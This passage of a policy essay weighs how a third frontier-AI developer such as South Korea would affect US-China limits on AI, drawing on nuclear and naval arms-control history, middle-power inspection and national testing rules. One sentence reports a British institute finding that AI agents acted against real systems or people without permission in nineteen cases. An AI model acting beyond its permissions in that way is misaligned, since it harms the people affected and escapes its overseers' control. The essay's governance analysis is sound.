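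Detection would require access across borders. OpenAI and Anthropic can admit the same American auditors, but a South Korean developer working on cyber defence would need its government's permission to admit foreign ones. The South Korean government would presumably want equal access to developers in California. If three governments each inspected the other two, they would need six inspection arrangements, compared with two for two governments. A joint inspectorate would be simpler if all three could agree on who ran it.

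Responding to a breach is probably the hardest part. Two parties can deter each other by threatening to resume development, but with three, carrying out that threat also punishes the party that kept its word, which must then resume as well or fall behind. A single breach could therefore end the agreement. If each party had a 10% chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others, the agreement would have a 35% chance of lasting five years with two parties and 21% with three. Penalties aimed only at the cheater, such as refusing it chips, could help the agreement survive.

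#### If a state-backed developer stayed out

Suppose South Korea's frontier programme matched the best Chinese models and its government rejected the limit. If the American companies stopped at the limit and the South Korean developer kept up its pace, it would catch up with them in about half a year. It would probably slow down, though, because followers learn from the leaders' new models. With no models above the limit to learn from, it would need to do original research to go further. The American companies might be able to hold back for a year or two, but probably not for a decade.

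AI developers could do little to a holdout themselves beyond refusing it access to their models. Only governments can withhold chips, and some of the industry's own staff asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The US could stop chip sales to South Korea, though that would work slowly, and the US has less power over Chinese developers. As with a voluntary slowdown, a South Korean refusal would matter most if China had already agreed.

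South Korea would still have a selfish reason to join an agreement that limits capability. The limit would be the same for everyone, so it wouldn't restrict a newcomer at first, and the newcomer could catch up while the leaders wait. Because the leaders would be giving something up, they may prefer limits on chips, which would preserve their lead. The newcomer would have an incentive to cheat later, when it reaches the limit.

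### How arms talks treated Britain and France

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem over the nuclear weapons of Britain and France. When the two superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missiles in 1972, Moscow declared that it could build more missile submarines if America's allies went beyond the nine they already had or were building. Washington rejected the claim. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut his medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the combined number of British and French missiles. The United States refused again, saying it could not bargain over other countries' weapons.

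Mikhail Gorbachev eventually dropped the demand, and the treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles without limiting British or French ones. The superpowers could accept this because each had more than 20,000 warheads, while Britain and France had a few hundred each. Third parties mattered more once the superpowers' totals fell. In 2020, when a treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, Washington wanted China in the next agreement. China refused, and Russia said that if China joined, Britain and France should too.

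Measured by compute, a South Korean or French AI developer would be small enough to leave out of an agreement, as Britain and France were left out of the US-Soviet nuclear arms treaties. Capability is the better measure if the aim is to prevent an AI that nobody can control, because one developer could defeat the agreement by building it. By that measure, a developer half a year behind the leaders is too close to ignore. China would probably also argue that a developer in a US-allied country running American chips should count as American, as Moscow argued about British and French nuclear forces. Washington replied then that those forces were independent, but it could not easily say the same of a developer whose supply of chips it controls.

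In arms control, one way to deal with an outsider without a three-sided treaty is to get a separate promise from it. West Germany had 72 Pershing 1a missiles, with American warheads, that the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty did not cover, and Moscow objected to them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute that August by promising to scrap them once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. A middle power could likewise promise to stay below a limit that Washington and Beijing had agreed.

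The other is an escape clause. France and Italy did not accept the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so the treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan to exceed them if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened their security. A similar clause would make it safer for AI developers to accept a limit before everyone had joined. But a training run is harder to observe than the construction of a battle cruiser, because it takes months inside an ordinary-looking building rather than years in plain view. A company that wanted to exceed the limit could therefore cite a rumour about someone else's model as justification.

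### Testing and mediating instead of building

Some researchers think that middle powers can do more for safety by checking other countries' models than by building their own. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a paper from January, develops this idea for "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity but cannot impose rules on others. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and this is unlikely to change soon.
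2. Governments therefore have to rely on procedures, such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules.
3. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's capabilities or promises.
4. A country that both of them need or trust can do some of the checking, and gains influence over the rules.

Tran describes three ways of doing this. South Korea delays its commitments, and won temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore works with different powers on different subjects, and companies have adopted the governance framework it published in 2019. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. For example, it used its G20 presidency in 2023 to emphasise development.

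These cases show that middle powers can bargain and write influential guidance, but not that either superpower would accept a middle power's certificate for a frontier model, which the fourth step requires. South Korea's waivers concerned chip factories and depended on Washington's goodwill. All three countries have since signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which won't help convince Beijing that they are neutral.

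#### The British attempt

Britain is trying to play this role through its AI Security Institute. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute reported in July 2026 that AI agents had acted against real systems or people without permission in nineteen cases across ten test runs. On 30 November it published a letter warning the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

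In September, Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He now wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four parts: people must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The G20 is a sensible forum for the compact because it includes the United States, China and every leading candidate for a third centre except the Emirates.

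Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs support from both superpowers. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Few people know what form the compact will take, and one person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing" (enikos.gr, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico). Britain also has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model, because the government wants international agreement first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

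#### Whether only builders get a hearing

Supporters of national AI projects reply that governments listen only to countries that build frontier systems. They can point to Britain, which lost early access to some American models in September at the White House's request. Before his November speech, Burnham had to phone the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. A country with a frontier developer would already know some of this and could offer its own restraint in negotiations.

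Nuclear history only partly supports this view, because countries without nuclear weapons could put a limit on the agenda but the nuclear powers largely decided its terms. Ireland, which has never had nuclear weapons, began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for a treaty against their spread, and the General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty that countries signed in 1968, which let the two keep their weapons.

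Countries that do not build the technology themselves have done better at verification. From 2007 Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, worked with Britain on ways to check that a warhead had been dismantled. In a 2009 exercise with a mock warhead, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the visiting inspectors. Their equipment was meant to confirm what an object was without revealing its design. AI inspectors would need something similar to test a model without learning how to copy it.

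A country that built its own frontier model might find it harder to become an inspector, because it would be asking competitors to open their laboratories. But its testers would have a frontier model to practise on. Testing is much cheaper than building a model. The American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. The $3.5 billion that South Korea's government plans to spend on its frontier programme could fund an institute the size of Britain's for more than forty years. Funding an institute seems the better use of the money if safety is the only goal, though it would leave South Korea without its own model if Washington cut off access.

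### A coalition against superintelligence

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens want middle powers to do much more than inspect. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), they argue that a superpower that built superintelligence would either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. A middle power can't win that race or stop it alone. If it sides with a superpower, it can only hope that the winner will respect its independence. They propose that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for Washington or Beijing:

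- Members ban dangerous AI research at home and let the others verify it.
- They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
- They agree in advance on red lines for outsiders, with penalties that rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and full economic isolation.
- In an extreme case, they treat an attempt to build superintelligence as an imminent threat, comparable to an armed attack, and claim a right to self-defence.

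Each new member increases the disadvantages of staying outside, until the superpowers are better off joining. The red lines are meant to help governments coordinate, since each is more likely to impose painful sanctions if it knows the others will do so at the same time.

The first members would make a large sacrifice by voluntarily giving up some of the access to American models that many governments fear losing. Washington could also offer individual members an exemption, as it could with a joint laboratory. The plan has some chance of working if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea join early and use their place in the chip supply chain, but all three depend on American protection.

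The military threat is the least believable part. The coalition would be threatening two countries with large nuclear arsenals, perhaps over a training run that its own experts could not agree on. International law allows self-defence against an armed attack, but states dispute how imminent an attack must be before they may act. Amadori and his co-authors would presumably answer that the risk of extinction justifies drastic measures. Someone who shares their forecast has reason to take the economic steps seriously even without the military threat.

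A third centre would fit awkwardly into this coalition. If South Korea joined while pushing its own developer towards the frontier, others would suspect it of trying to stop its competitors. But if it reached the frontier and then stopped, its example would be more persuasive than a promise from a country with no frontier development to stop.

Existing laws give such a coalition little to build on. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but few concerned loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction. The jurisdictions that address loss of control define it differently. New South Wales, for example, asks for emergency shutdown switches, while India asks for human approval of critical actions. Of the 39 absolute bans in the sample, 27 don't specify how to detect a breach.

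### Would governments bind their own champions?

Almost any third centre would fall under the domestic rules of one of the same twenty jurisdictions. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are binding, and the rest are guidance, strategies and bills. They found 136 provisions on testing and verifying models, of which six are legally binding. Only two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea (the abstract counts only the EU). Ninety of the 136 allow or require the organisation to assess itself.

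| Jurisdiction | Main approach to testing general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of the riskiest models must test them, and the AI Office can fine them |
| South Korea | Binding duties to assess and manage risk, but no catastrophic risks named |
| Britain | A state institute tests what companies choose to submit |
| Japan | Guidance, plus requirements for companies that sell to the government |
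| United Arab Emirates | Guidance from the central bank and a certification scheme in one free zone |
| India | Voluntary guidelines |

On paper, the rules mostly apply equally to domestic and foreign companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral Large 4 may or may not exceed that threshold, since Mistral's chips could have supplied up to about twice that amount. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which its own frontier programme could exceed but most of this year's Claude models would not. The maximum fine under the South Korean law is 30 million won, about $22,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

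Having a national AI company can affect a government's position on regulation. In November 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments did not get their way, and the final law kept binding duties for the most powerful models. But neither company was close to the frontier then, and a government that had spent billions on a frontier model would have much more to lose from a strict rule.

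In South Korea, the science ministry that administers the AI law also runs the frontier programme, and the state plans to own shares in the developer. In the Emirates, the national security adviser controls G42. Legal exemptions can also limit oversight. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and Schwab and colleagues report similar exemptions elsewhere. South Korea wants its frontier model partly for cyber defence, so some of the model's most dangerous uses might fall outside the ordinary rules.

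A government has more power over a domestic company than over an American one, because the domestic company cannot threaten to leave the market as easily. South Korea disqualified Naver, one of its largest technology companies, from its national AI project for borrowing parts of a Chinese model. But the rule against borrowing protected the project, and the government has yet to show that it would delay the project for safety.

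The Volkswagen emissions case suggests that foreign regulators can catch what domestic ones miss. German authorities approved diesel cars whose software cheated in emissions tests, and American regulators exposed the deception in 2015. The EU has a similar advantage with the French company Mistral, because the European Commission's AI Office, rather than the French government, enforces the rules on frontier models. South Korea, Japan and the Emirates have no regulator above their national governments. If one of them built a frontier model, letting testers from another country examine it before release would be a stronger safeguard than a strict law enforced by its own ministry.
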